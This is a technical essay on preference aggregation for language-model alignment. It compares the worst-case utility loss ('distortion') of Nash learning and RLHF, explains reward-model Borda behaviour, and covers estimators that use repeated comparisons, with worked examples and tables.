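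One of those rivals is π*, the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The developer has no idea which policy this is, but the Nash policy holds its own against all of them. The third step is to put π* into the second player's seat and apply the lemma's upper bound:

0 ≤ E[p(x₁ beats x₂)] − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(π_Nash) − s·U(π*)

Rearranging gives

U(π*) / U(π_Nash) ≤ (β/4) / s = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

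This is exactly the ratio of slopes in the lower bound, so the two results match at every β.

The guarantee holds for any pair distribution μ, as long as every pair of answers sometimes comes up. Gölz and colleagues extend it to cases in which the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. The guarantee also holds for any reference policy and any budget. The proof uses only one fact about the KL limit, that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so other measures of distance that give such a set would also work.

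The guarantee also holds when developers penalize distance from the reference policy instead of imposing a hard cap on it, because the two approaches are equivalent for Nash learning, as they are for RLHF. The trained policy then achieves at least the guaranteed fraction of the average utility of any policy that is no further from the reference.

### Finite data

So far the win rates have been exact. With n users who each make d comparisons among m answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's expected average utility is at least

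U(π*)/R − O( (1/β) × √( log(mn) / (n × min{1, d·μ_min²}) ) + log(mn) / (n·β·μ_min²) )

where R is the limit and μ_min is the probability of drawing the rarest answer. The square root is the usual sampling error, which halves when the number of users quadruples, and the last term shrinks faster still. The logarithm is the price of estimating all the win rates accurately at once. The factor 1/β converts errors in win rates into errors in utility.

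The square of μ_min appears because comparing two rare answers requires drawing both. More comparisons per user help only until d·μ_min² reaches 1. Beyond that, a user would mostly compare pairs she has already seen, and she might repeat her answers.

With 1,000 equally likely answers, μ_min² is one millionth. Even with a billion users making one comparison each, the square-root term would be about 0.04 at β = ln 99, and the theorem multiplies that term by an unspecified constant. A language model has far more possible answers than that, so in practice the result depends on how well a preference model generalises from the pairs it has seen.

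### What the guarantee leaves out

A worst-case ratio is a poor guide to how well Nash learning does on a particular population. In the earlier example, b narrowly beats a despite having lower average utility, so Nash learning without a binding budget always answers b. This gives an average utility of 0.085, compared with 0.15 for always answering a and 0.118 for choosing between them by coin toss.

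The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, but falling slightly short adds only a limited loss. If no permitted rival beats the trained policy by a margin of more than δ, the proof still holds with an extra loss of at most 2δ/β. For example, if the strongest rival wins 52.5% of comparisons, its margin is 0.05 and the extra loss is at most 0.022 at β = ln 99. However, a developer can test a large model against only a few rivals, and a much stronger one may exist.

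This analysis treats each prompt as a separate game, whereas a real model has to generalise from one prompt to another. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole population and, as Brodkey and colleagues point out, does not extend to subgroups.

### Random answers

A policy that draws its answers at random may give two people who ask the same question answers of very different value, and someone might object to that. But language models already sample their answers, and avoiding randomness has a drawback, as the tie example showed.

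Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, measured how much giving up randomness worsens distortion in elections with no KL budget, where voters make random Bradley–Terry errors. For large β, every deterministic rule that uses only the pairwise margins, rounded to some fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about (5/8)β, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries. The worst case is therefore at least a quarter worse without randomness. They also proved that the distortion of Copeland's rule, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests, never exceeds twice the limit. At β = ln 99, the limit is 2.34, so Copeland's distortion is at most 4.69. A developer who dislikes lotteries can therefore still have a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows.

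The lottery can also be unstable. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of an answer does not change a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can, however close they are. Near-copies are common in language because answers can be paraphrased. The bound on distortion still holds because it applies to any set of answers, so the instability affects which answers users see more than how badly the average user can fare.

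### When the choice curve is unknown

The indeterminacy result of Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), which Gölz and colleagues contrast with their own, applies when the developer doesn't know the choice curve, for example because β is unknown. It therefore doesn't seem to undermine a guarantee built on the Bradley–Terry curve.

Even for a single user, win rates may not determine which policy gives higher average utility. Suppose she prefers x to y 90% of the time, y to z 70% of the time and x to z 95.5% of the time. The developer can always answer y, or answer x 30% of the time and z 70% of the time, or mix these two policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap between x and y is 2.6 times the gap between y and z, which makes the second policy slightly better. But another S-shaped curve relating utility gaps to win rates fits the same three rates with the first gap only twice the second,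 and then always answering y is better.

Nash learning uses only the win rates, so it chooses y, which beats the gamble 52% of the time, whichever curve is correct. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with β = ln 99 and z is worthless, this choice yields a utility of 0.184 when 0.199 was available. The proof also works for any symmetric curve that flattens out in the same way, using that curve's own two slopes. For the normal curve, the guarantee again matches the lower bound. But the developer can't know how large the worst-case loss is without knowing the curve.

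The example has only one user, so nobody disagrees, and a reward model fitted with the correct curve would recover her utilities and rank the gamble highest. Nash learning can therefore lose utility under a constraint even when standard RLHF would lose none.

### Training language models this way

Linear programming can solve the game for a short list of answers in time that grows polynomially with the length of the list, but a language model has too many possible answers to list. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, says the main drawback of Nash learning is that it requires both maximizing and minimizing, while RLHF requires only one.

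In practice, developers use self-play, in which the model's answers are compared with each other. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, scores each answer by its win rate against the current policy. It then multiplies the answer's probability by e^(win rate/η), rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats, where η controls the size of each step. In the colour example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities would first move towards red, which has the highest average win rate. As red became more common, green would gain because it beats red, and blue would then gain because it beats green. The policy can keep circling, but its average over all rounds converges to the equilibrium.

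Munos and colleagues tested several Nash learning algorithms against RLHF on a summarisation task. Their preference model had an accuracy of about 0.78 on held-out comparisons, against 0.76 for a reward model of the same size. According to the 2026 survey, summaries from one of the Nash-trained models beat the RLHF model's summaries in 59.8% of comparisons. That is a clear preference, but Nash learning optimises win rates. If the judges had been a varied group of users with β = ln 99, either model could have had the higher average utility, as is the case for any win rate between 38% and 62%.

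In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of DNO and applied it to two small open models. They used about 64,000 prompts, split over three rounds. In each round the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. They kept pairs in which one answer scored at least 5 and the other at least 2 points less (or 1, if the model had beaten GPT-4o). They then trained on these pairs with DPO, using the current model as the reference policy, and mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds.

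For the evaluation, GPT-4o judged each model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The win rates below include a statistical correction for length.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After three rounds of DNO | Average length before and after DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% | 2,237 → 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 1,375 → 7,506 characters |

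The trained Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which won 41.4%. When a larger open model from the same family replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral, so the method doesn't require a proprietary rater.

The procedure is practical at this scale, but these numbers are weak evidence for the Nash objective itself. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater, the opponent and the judge. The ordinary DPO run learned from older answers by other models, whereas DNO used fresh answers along with GPT-4o's. In a separate set of runs, each of three changes lowered the score by between 6 and 10 points: removing GPT-4o's answers, dropping the earlier pairs, and keeping only the pairs that GPT-4o's answer won.

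Tsai and colleagues also warn that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical method. Exact DNO uses the size of each difference in win rates, while the practical version keeps only large differences in ratings and treats them all as clear wins. The practical version also returns a single model from the end of training rather than the average over rounds.

Most importantly, with a single rater there are no disagreements to average over. Testing the distortion theorem would require training on comparisons from a varied population and then measuring its members' average utility, which a win rate judged by GPT-4o does not capture.

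## How much worse a single reward model can do, and its defence

Standard RLHF starts from the same comparisons as Nash learning but reduces them to one reward per answer. Gölz and colleagues proved that this can lose far more average utility than the limit makes unavoidable. At β = ln 99, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least a third larger than Nash learning's, even when nothing ties the model to a reference policy. Under less favourable conditions, RLHF's worst-case loss has no upper bound. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF by attributing its exponential losses to which answers users are asked to compare. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

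### A reward model ranks answers by their share of wins

Fitting a reward model means choosing the rewards r that make the recorded choices most probable. At the best fit, no small change to the reward of any answer x can raise that probability. With unlimited data and both answers drawn independently from μ, this gives one equation per answer:

Σ_y μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y) · p(x beats y)

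The right-hand side is x's Borda score, the share of its comparisons that it wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The left-hand side is the share that the fitted model predicts. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's overall share of wins, but not necessarily the win rate of any particular pair.

Let G(t) = Σ_y μ(y) · σ(t − r(y)). The left-hand side is then G(r(x)). G is increasing and is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Gölz and colleagues credit this observation to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). Without a KL budget, RLHF moves all probability to the answer with the highest reward, so it always gives the Borda winner.

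DPO optimises the same objective, so it gives the same answer. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that maximises the Borda score directly, does too.

If all users had the same utilities, the Bradley–Terry formula would fit every win rate exactly and the best answer would have the highest reward. When users' utilities differ, the formula no longer fits every win rate exactly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues found that pooled RLHF differs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a variance term that depends on how widely preferences are spread.

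The Borda winner can be a good choice. In the colour example, the best answer is red, with an average utility of 0.575, and Nash learning achieved only 87% of that. If users see the three colours equally often, the Borda scores are 54.5% for red, 48.5% for green and 47.0% for blue, so RLHF always answers red and achieves the full 0.575.

However, Borda scores depend on which answers users see. Suppose 80% of the answers shown are red and each of the others makes up 10%. Most of green's comparisons are now with red, which it beats 54.9% of the time. Green's Borda score rises to 53.0% and red's falls to 51.4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. RLHF therefore answers green, with an average utility of 0.475. Nash learning uses each pair's win rate separately, so with enough data its policy stays the same.

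### The loss without a KL budget

Gölz and colleagues proved that without a KL budget, the distortion of RLHF is at most R², where R is the limit for all methods. At β = ln 99, R is 2.34 and R² is 5.50. By contrast, the Borda count's distortion has no finite bound in elections where voters make no random errors.

The proof applies the linearisation lemma twice. Let w be the Borda winner, x* the answer with the highest average utility, and U(μ) the average utility of an answer drawn from μ. As before, s stands for σ(β) − 1/2, and R is (β/4)/s. Averaging the lemma's bounds over opponents drawn from μ gives

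Borda score of w − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(w) − s·U(μ)

Borda score of x* − 1/2 ≥ s·U(x*) − (β/4)·U(μ)

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so Borda scores average 1/2 and the winner's is at least 1/2. By the upper line, U(μ) is then at most R·U(w). In other words, a random answer is at most R times as good as the one RLHF chooses. Since w also scores at least as high as x*, the two lines combine to give

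U(x*) ≤ R·U(w) + (R − 1)·U(μ) ≤ R²·U(w)

A loss close to R² is therefore possible only if RLHF chooses an answer much worse than a random one. If the Borda winner is at least as good as a random answer, the same inequality limits the loss to 2R − 1, which is 3.69 at β = ln 99.

No one has shown that the loss can reach R², but Gölz and colleagues did prove that it can exceed R. Their population has three answers and three groups of users. These numbers are close to the worst case of this kind at β = ln 99:

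| Share of users (rounded) | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.0099 |

In pairwise comparisons, a and b tie, and c narrowly beats b. If 99% of the answers shown are b, each answer's Borda score depends almost entirely on how it does against b, so c scores highest and RLHF always outputs it. But a has 3.1 times the average utility of c. This gap combines two differences that the comparisons hide, since b has 2.3 times the average utility of c but narrowly loses to it, and a has 1.3 times the average utility of b but only ties with it.

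In the comparisons, a beats c 50.7% of the time, but RLHF neglects this evidence because the pair comes up so rarely that it barely affects the Borda scores. Nash learning would never answer c, because a beats c and does at least as well as c against every other alternative except b, against which it does very slightly worse.

With the best choice of numbers, the construction gives a lower bound of

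R × max over γ between 0 and 1 of [1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2)]

where γ is how much more the first group in the table above, the 2.3%, values b than a (0.43 in that example). The bracket always exceeds 1 at its maximum, so RLHF's guarantee is worse than Nash learning's at every β:

| β | Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
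| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's worst case lies between a lower bound that approaches β, which is twice the limit, and an upper bound that grows like β²/4. RLHF also has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning when data are limited. As β shrinks, its error term grows like 1/β², compared with 1/β for Nash learning.

### The loss with a KL budget

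Without a KL constraint, only the order of the rewards matters. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that with a KL constraint, the sizes of the differences between rewards generally matter too, because they determine how far the model moves towards one answer rather than another. The reference policy may also put the highest-reward answer out of reach, in which case the outcome depends on how accurately the reward model ranks the other answers.

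Gölz and colleagues use a second problem, again with three answers, to show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. A small minority of users value b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. The best answer is c, but the reference policy almost never gives it and splits its probability about equally between a and b. The KL budget is log 2, which is just enough to move nearly all the probability to either a or b, so in practice the developer has to choose between those two.

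However, nearly all the comparisons are with c. Suppose β = ln 99 and the minority is 3.3%. Then a and b each win 4.2% of their comparisons with c, because the majority sometimes picks a by mistake and the minority wants b. If the minority is slightly larger, b has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward, so RLHF produces b. But the average utility is 0.210 for a and 0.033 for b, so RLHF's result is worse by a factor of 6.4.

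The next table gives the loss for the smallest minority that puts b ahead and for a larger minority of 10e^−β, which gives b a clear lead. Both columns are for a reference policy with a vanishingly small probability of giving c.

| β | Smallest minority | Loss with this minority | Loss with a minority of 10e^−β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 3.3% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.12% | 108 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 641 | 220 |

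(The sketch of this proof in the paper's main text gives the minority's share, and b's average utility, as of order e^β. The exponent should be −β.)

The loss is so large because the majority's preference for a over b shows up only in comparisons with c. These users find both answers far worse than c, and the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat at such wide gaps, so improving an answer from b's level to a's hardly changes how often it beats c. The minority's preference for b falls on a much steeper part of the curve, where the same difference in utility changes the win rate more.

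Gölz and colleagues chose utilities that show how the loss grows, not ones that maximise it, so their modest figures at β = ln 99 are a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose instead that half of all users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the other half value b at 0.005 and the rest at 0. Then a and b each win about 25.8% of their comparisons with c, with b marginally ahead, although a is 20 times as valuable on average. As the utilities of a and b shrink, the ratio approaches 25, which is the slope of the curve at a gap of 0 divided by its slope at a gap of 1. At this β, which Gölz and colleagues also use to illustrate Nash learning's guarantee, RLHF can therefore lose more than ten times as much as that guarantee allows.

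### How rarely the reference policy must give c

These losses require the reference policy to give c astronomically rarely. Because c has by far the highest reward, RLHF spends part of its budget on c whenever it can, and even a little of c adds a lot of average utility. The following figures are for β = 10 and a minority of 10e^−10, where the loss can approach 220:

| Probability of c in the reference policy | log(μ(c)/π_ref(c)) | Loss under RLHF |
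|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 10^−20 | 46 | 4.4 |
| 10^−50 | 115 | 66 |
| 10^−100 | 230 | 217 |

When the reference model gives c once in a million answers, RLHF raises this rate to about 7%, and c then supplies most of the trained model's average utility. The loss is then only 1.3. It becomes severe only when users spend nearly all their time judging an answer that the model would almost never write.

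If the developer instead drew the compared answers from the reference policy itself, nearly all informative comparisons would be between a and b. The majority prefers a by 1/β, so a would win about 73% of these comparisons whenever the minority is tiny, and RLHF would choose correctly. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged that their proof relies on μ, the distribution of compared answers, differing from the reference policy. They left open how large the distortion is when the two are equal. Their only lower bound for that case is the one that also holds without a KL budget, which is 3.15 at β = ln 99.

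### When pairs are not drawn independently

So far, each answer has faced the same mix of opponents. Gölz and colleagues also consider developers who draw the two answers together, so that some pairs come up much more often than others. The function G then differs from answer to answer, and an answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons need not get a higher reward. They prove that RLHF's distortion is unbounded in this setting for every β.

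A chain of answers shows how a loss can grow without limit. Let β = ln 99, and take two groups of users, one 2.3 times as large as the other. Everyone in the larger group values the first answer at 1, and the smaller group values it at 0. With each later answer, another tenth of the larger group goes from valuing the answer at 1 to valuing it at 0, while everyone in the smaller group values it 0.1 more than the previous one. After ten steps, the larger group values the answer at 0 and the smaller group at 1, so average utility has fallen by a factor of 2.3.

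Even so, each answer narrowly beats the one before it. Each member of the smaller group gains 0.1, which raises their chance of choosing the new answer by 0.1129. At each step, a tenth of the larger group loses 1, which lowers their chance by 0.49. The larger group is 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, so these losses subtract 0.1 × 2.3 × 0.49 = 0.1127 per member of the smaller group, slightly less than the 0.1129 gained.

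The chain can continue with a third group, which is 2.3 times smaller than the second and gets no utility from any of the answers so far. The second group's utility then falls a tenth at a time as the third group's rises. Ten of these stages take 100 steps and reduce average utility by a factor of about 4,100. All the groups fit into one population, with the largest making up 57% of users.

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step. RLHF without a KL budget therefore selects the last answer, which hardly anyone values. The first answer would beat it 78% of the time, but users compare the two so rarely that these comparisons have almost no influence on the fit. Adding more stages can make the loss arbitrarily large. The same argument works for any β above 0, although each stage loses little when β is small.

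Nash learning still loses at most a factor of 2.34 here. With enough data, it learns the win rate of the first answer against the last, no matter how rarely the two are compared, and gives that win rate full weight.

### The defence

Oko and colleagues argue that exponential distortion comes from the mismatch between μ and the reference policy and is not a fundamental property of RLHF. They measure this mismatch with B, an upper bound on the log of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for an answer. In the table above, the ratio for c would require a B of at least 14 in the top row and 230 in the bottom row.

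They prove upper and lower bounds on the distortion of RLHF with reward clipping, for several ranges of KL regularisation strength. In a range they call representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If μ equals the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, the same as Nash learning's, so RLHF is then optimal up to a constant factor.

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest end of that range. Developers already use it to discourage models from exploiting errors in a reward model. It can also help in the three-answer example. At β = 10, with the larger minority, the fitted rewards of a and b are about 8.0 and 7.6 points below c's. If the developer raises every reward that is more than 5 points below the best one to exactly 5 points below it, a and b tie. RLHF then no longer favours b and leaves the two about equally likely,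 so it keeps at least about half of a's average utility instead of almost none.

A bound of order βB cannot hold for unclipped RLHF at every KL budget, so the clipping and the range of KL strengths are real restrictions. In the same example at β = 20, if the reference policy gives c with probability e^−1000, then βB is 20,000, but ordinary RLHF with a KL budget of log 2 still loses a factor of about 2.4 million. More generally, a B of order β² is enough to keep the loss exponential in this construction. This matters more for theory than for practice, since users with β = 20 would pick the worst answer over the best only about once in 485 million comparisons.

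In practice, B can be large for ordinary text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose another model wrote the answers that users compared, and gave each token 1.2 times the probability that the reference policy gives it. For a 300-token answer, the logarithm is then about 55. At β = ln 99, βB is about 250, and a guarantee that loose is almost useless. The theorem doesn't rule out a loss that large, but the actual loss may be much smaller.

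Such mismatches can easily arise when developers reuse reward models. The training recipe for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open language model, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, so the answers in the reward model's comparison data may not resemble those of the new model.

Oko and colleagues claim in their lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the distributions match. This would be too strong as a guarantee for every population, because the limit of 2.34 at β = ln 99 applies to every method whether or not the distributions match.

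Constant factors also matter at realistic values of β. Nash learning's distortion is close to β/2 when β is large, whereas "of order β" could mean β, 2β or 10β. For RLHF without clipping, the lower bound of 3.15 applies even when μ equals the reference policy, because the proof still works if the developer uses the same lopsided distribution for both and sets a budget large enough to permit every policy. Matching the distributions removes the exponential loss, but it doesn't give unclipped RLHF as good a guarantee as Nash learning's.

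Matching how often each answer appears also does not help when the two answers in a pair are correlated. In the chain, almost every answer appears equally often, and RLHF would still choose the last one even if the reference policy gave the answers in exactly the same proportions. The defence requires drawing the two answers in each pair independently and from the right distribution.

All of these bounds are for the worst population, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. At β = 4, where the limit is 2.07, they calculated the distortion of Nash learning separately for six overlapping groups, and the worst group's distortion averaged 1.27. They did not test RLHF, so their results don't show how much average utility a developer would gain by switching from RLHF to Nash learning.

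The case against RLHF is therefore strongest when developers train on comparisons between answers from other models, or choose pairs selectively. Developers who keep RLHF can reduce the risk by sampling both answers in every pair independently from the reference model, and by clipping the rewards. The sampling requirement makes old comparisons harder to reuse, because each new reference model would need fresh ones. With enough data, Nash learning's guarantee holds wherever the compared answers come from.

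## The case for changing the feedback

At β = ln 99, Nash learning may lose more than half of the achievable average utility, and no other algorithm can guarantee a better result from one comparison per user. Gölz and colleagues ask whether "a little additional information" would get below the limit. A developer could ask each user for more comparisons, repeat the same question, ask how much better one answer is, or measure how long the user takes to choose.

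### Several comparisons from each user

The smallest change is to have each user compare several different pairs. The second part of the lower bound covers this case, and it depends on how a method treats a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer in head-to-head comparisons. Any method that never gives a Condorcet loser more than a 1/m chance, where m is the number of answers, has a distortion of at least the old limit, however many comparisons each user makes.

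The proof slightly alters the population in which every comparison is a coin toss. Suppose the majority value each ordinary answer at 0.101 instead of 0.1. The special answer a now wins 49.9% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it is a Condorcet loser. A method that satisfies the condition has to avoid it, even though its average utility is still 2.28 times theirs. The loss approaches the limit as m grows and the majority's utility shrinks. Gölz and colleagues note that a similar proof covers methods that almost always choose an answer that beats all the others.

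Nash learning and RLHF without a KL budget both satisfy the condition. They use only how often answers win, not which choices came from the same person, so extra comparisons per user add data without improving their guarantees.

In this population, the answer that loses to every rival has the highest average utility, even though choosing it may seem perverse. A developer who cares only about average utility has no reason to accept a rule against choosing it, because such a rule is justified only if win rates are a good guide to average utility.

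A method that violates it can do better by using patterns within each user's choices. In the population where every win rate is exactly 50%, suppose each user compares a with two of the other answers, and her two choices are independent given her utilities. A member of the minority chooses a both times with probability 98%, and a member of the majority does so with probability 15%. Overall, a wins both comparisons 30.5% of the time and loses both equally often. Any other answer wins both of its comparisons only 25% of the time, so the method can identify a as the answer that divides users.

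That doesn't yet show whether a is good or bad. In a mirror-image population, the minority value everything except a at 1, while the majority value a at 0.1 and everything else at 0. Pairs of choices have the same distribution in both populations, but a is the worst answer in the mirror image. Three comparisons per user are enough to tell the two populations apart. In the original population, a wins all three 22.9% of the time and loses all three 18.7% of the time, and in the mirror image these figures are swapped.

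Gölz and colleagues call a voting rule that exploits such correlations "arguably unnatural". It also relies on users in this population valuing all the ordinary answers equally, so that comparing a with two of them measures the same utility gap twice. In most populations, the gap differs from pair to pair. The theorem makes no assumption about how one user's choices relate to each other, so it allows for users who try to be consistent.

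### Whole rankings

Someone who ranks r answers provides r(r − 1)/2 comparisons at once. Gölz and colleagues extend their model to rankings and find that the guarantee for Nash learning still holds, with a smaller finite-data error because no pair comes up twice for the same user. The lower bound on distortion for methods that avoid Condorcet losers also holds, so splitting rankings into pairs does not get these methods below that bound.

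Whole rankings contain information that is lost when they are split into pairs and pooled across users. Suppose users rank answer a and two ordinary answers by the Plackett–Luce model, in which they fill each place by a random choice among the answers that remain. In the population with 50% win rates, a comes first 37.9% of the time, second 24.3% and last 37.9%. If everyone were indifferent, each figure would be a third. The win rates are identical in the two cases, so a developer who keeps only pooled pairs can't tell them apart. The identifiability results of Zhao and colleagues also depend on keeping each ranking whole.

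### Repeating the same comparison

If every user compared every pair many times independently, the developer could recover everyone's utilities up to a constant and reduce the distortion to 1. Aiyer and Shao ask how few repeats would be enough. They study a leaderboard that ranks language models by average utility across users and tasks. For each sampled user and task, the developer picks two models and collects d independent comparisons of their answers. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

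Let p be one user's probability of choosing x over y. The probability of a particular sequence of d choices, w of them for x, is p^w (1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree d, so its average over users depends only on the first d moments of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Even with infinitely many users, d comparisons per user determine only these moments. One comparison per user gives only the average of p, which is the win rate.

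In the tie example the average of p is 1/2, and swapping the labels of the two answers replaces p with 1 − p. A second comparison can't distinguish the world where a is better from the one where b is, because the average of (1 − p)² is 1 − 2 × 1/2 plus the average of p², which equals the average of p². This holds for every tie, whatever the population. The third moment does differ, since the average of p³ is 0.229 when a is the better answer and 0.187 when b is.

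### From repeated choices to a utility gap

Aiyer and Shao show that the obvious method, which averages separate estimates of each user's gap, can produce the wrong ranking when each estimate is clipped to the possible range of −1 to 1. When a user's true gap is 1, random error can lower her clipped estimate but not raise it, so the estimate is too low on average by an amount of order 1/√d. Suppose that slightly more than a third of users prefer x by 1 and the rest prefer y by 1/2. Then x is slightly better on average, but the error in the first group's estimates can put y ahead, and adding users makes the wrong ranking more certain. The method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving Δ quadruples this minimum.

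A better estimator starts from a series for the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ over k ≥ 1 of [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k

The term p^k is the probability that the user chooses x in k comparisons out of k. If she chooses x in W of her d comparisons, there are C(d, k) ways to pick k of them, and C(W, k) of these contain only choices of x. The fraction C(W, k)/C(d, k) therefore equals p^k on average, for any k up to d. Dividing each fraction by k and adding them up gives

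Σ from k = 1 to d of C(W, k) / (k × C(d, k)) = H_d − H_(d−W)

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number and H₀ = 0. The same sum for choices of y gives H_d − H_W. Subtracting it leaves

estimated gap = (H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

(Where this first appears in the proof in Aiyer and Shao's appendix, H_d is a misprint for H_W.) This estimate's average is the series above, cut off after d terms and divided by β. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

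With one comparison the score H_W − H_(d−W) is 1 or −1, and its average is the ordinary margin. With two it is 1.5, 0 or −1.5, and its average is 1.5 times the margin. Both averages are zero in the tie example. With three comparisons per user, the result is:

| Times the user chooses a | Score | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 22.9% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 35.5% |
| 0 | −1.83 | 18.7% |

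The average score is 0.014, so a correctly comes out ahead. In the world with the labels swapped it is −0.014.

Dividing by β gives an estimated gap of 0.003, but the true gap is 0.106. The estimate rises to 0.034 with 10 repeats, 0.070 with 30 and 0.097 with 100. More repeats also reduce the number of users needed to put the expected score two standard errors above zero, from about 32,000 with three repeats to about 330 with ten.

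Three repeats aren't always enough even to get the ranking right. In the earlier example, where a wins 47.8% of its comparisons despite its higher average utility, the harmonic estimator ranks b above a until each user makes eight comparisons.

### How many repeats are necessary

Aiyer and Shao prove that the harmonic estimator needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. They get the same order by calibrating the truncated estimates. A user's estimate can take at most d + 1 values, and a linear program assigns a corrected value to each so that the expected result is close to the true gap, whatever that gap is. The corrected values may lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

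No method can improve on this order. The log-odds function is not a polynomial, but a polynomial of degree d can approximate it with an error that shrinks exponentially in d. Aiyer and Shao use the points where the best approximation errs most to build two populations that agree on the first d moments of p, so d repeats give identical data for both. Yet the average utility gap has opposite signs in the two populations and is at least as large as the approximation error. Telling them apart requires enough repeats to bring that error below Δ, which takes on the order of log(1/Δ).

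A third method, known as Russian roulette, saves comparisons by stopping at random. It draws a number K for each user, collects K comparisons, and gives more weight to the later terms of the series to make up for the users who stopped before reaching them. K has a maximum of order log(1/Δ), but its average stays below a fixed number however small Δ is. A developer needs some idea of Δ to set the maximum, but Aiyer and Shao also give a version without one.

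They treat β as fixed, and the constants depend heavily on it. For the harmonic estimator, their proof asks for

d ≥ log(16 / (β × (1 − σ(β)) × Δ)) / log(1/σ(β))

For a gap of 0.106, as in the tie example, this comes to 21 repeats at β = 1 and 806 at β = ln 99. Careful users choose the better answer almost every time, so it takes many repeats to catch the rare mistakes that show how large their gaps are. That many repeats is enough for any population, but the tie example needed only three. The randomised method needs fewer comparisons. With the settings from Aiyer and Shao's experiments, it would use at most 2.3 per user on average at β = 1 and 5.3 at β = ln 99, although its estimates are noisier.

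### Experiments with repeated comparisons

Aiyer and Shao tested the four methods at β = 1. Their synthetic population covers five models, two of which have nearly equal average utility. In the most divided version, about a third of users prefer one of these two by a utility difference of 1, and the rest prefer the other by 0.49. For a second population, they sorted prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models, into 30 groups. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes in each group, then rescaled the scores of five models so that their average utilities were 0.005 apart. The table gives the smallest tested number of repeats at which each method would rank all five models correctly with unlimited data.

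| Population | Truncated | Calibrated | Harmonic | Randomised (average number used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Δ = 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic, Δ = 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.84 |
| Synthetic, Δ = 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.14 |
| Synthetic, Δ = 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.24 |
| Arena-based, actual mix of prompts | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Arena-based, hardest mix of prompts | 96 | 16 | 4 | 1.84 |

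The results match the theory's main prediction. The truncated method deteriorates quickly as Δ shrinks, and the other methods barely change. But the problem appears only in extreme cases. In the synthetic population, one comparison was enough to rank all the models when Δ was 0.02 or more, or when at most 70% of users belonged to the two opposed groups. With the real mix of Arena prompts, one comparison was always enough. Aiyer and Shao had to reweight the prompt groups by up to a factor of five to make the truncated method fail.

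This is expected at β = 1, where the limit on distortion is only 1.08. There is far more to gain from repeats at β = ln 99, which the experiments don't cover. The Arena-based population also can't show how large real differences in average utility are, because Aiyer and Shao set those averages themselves.

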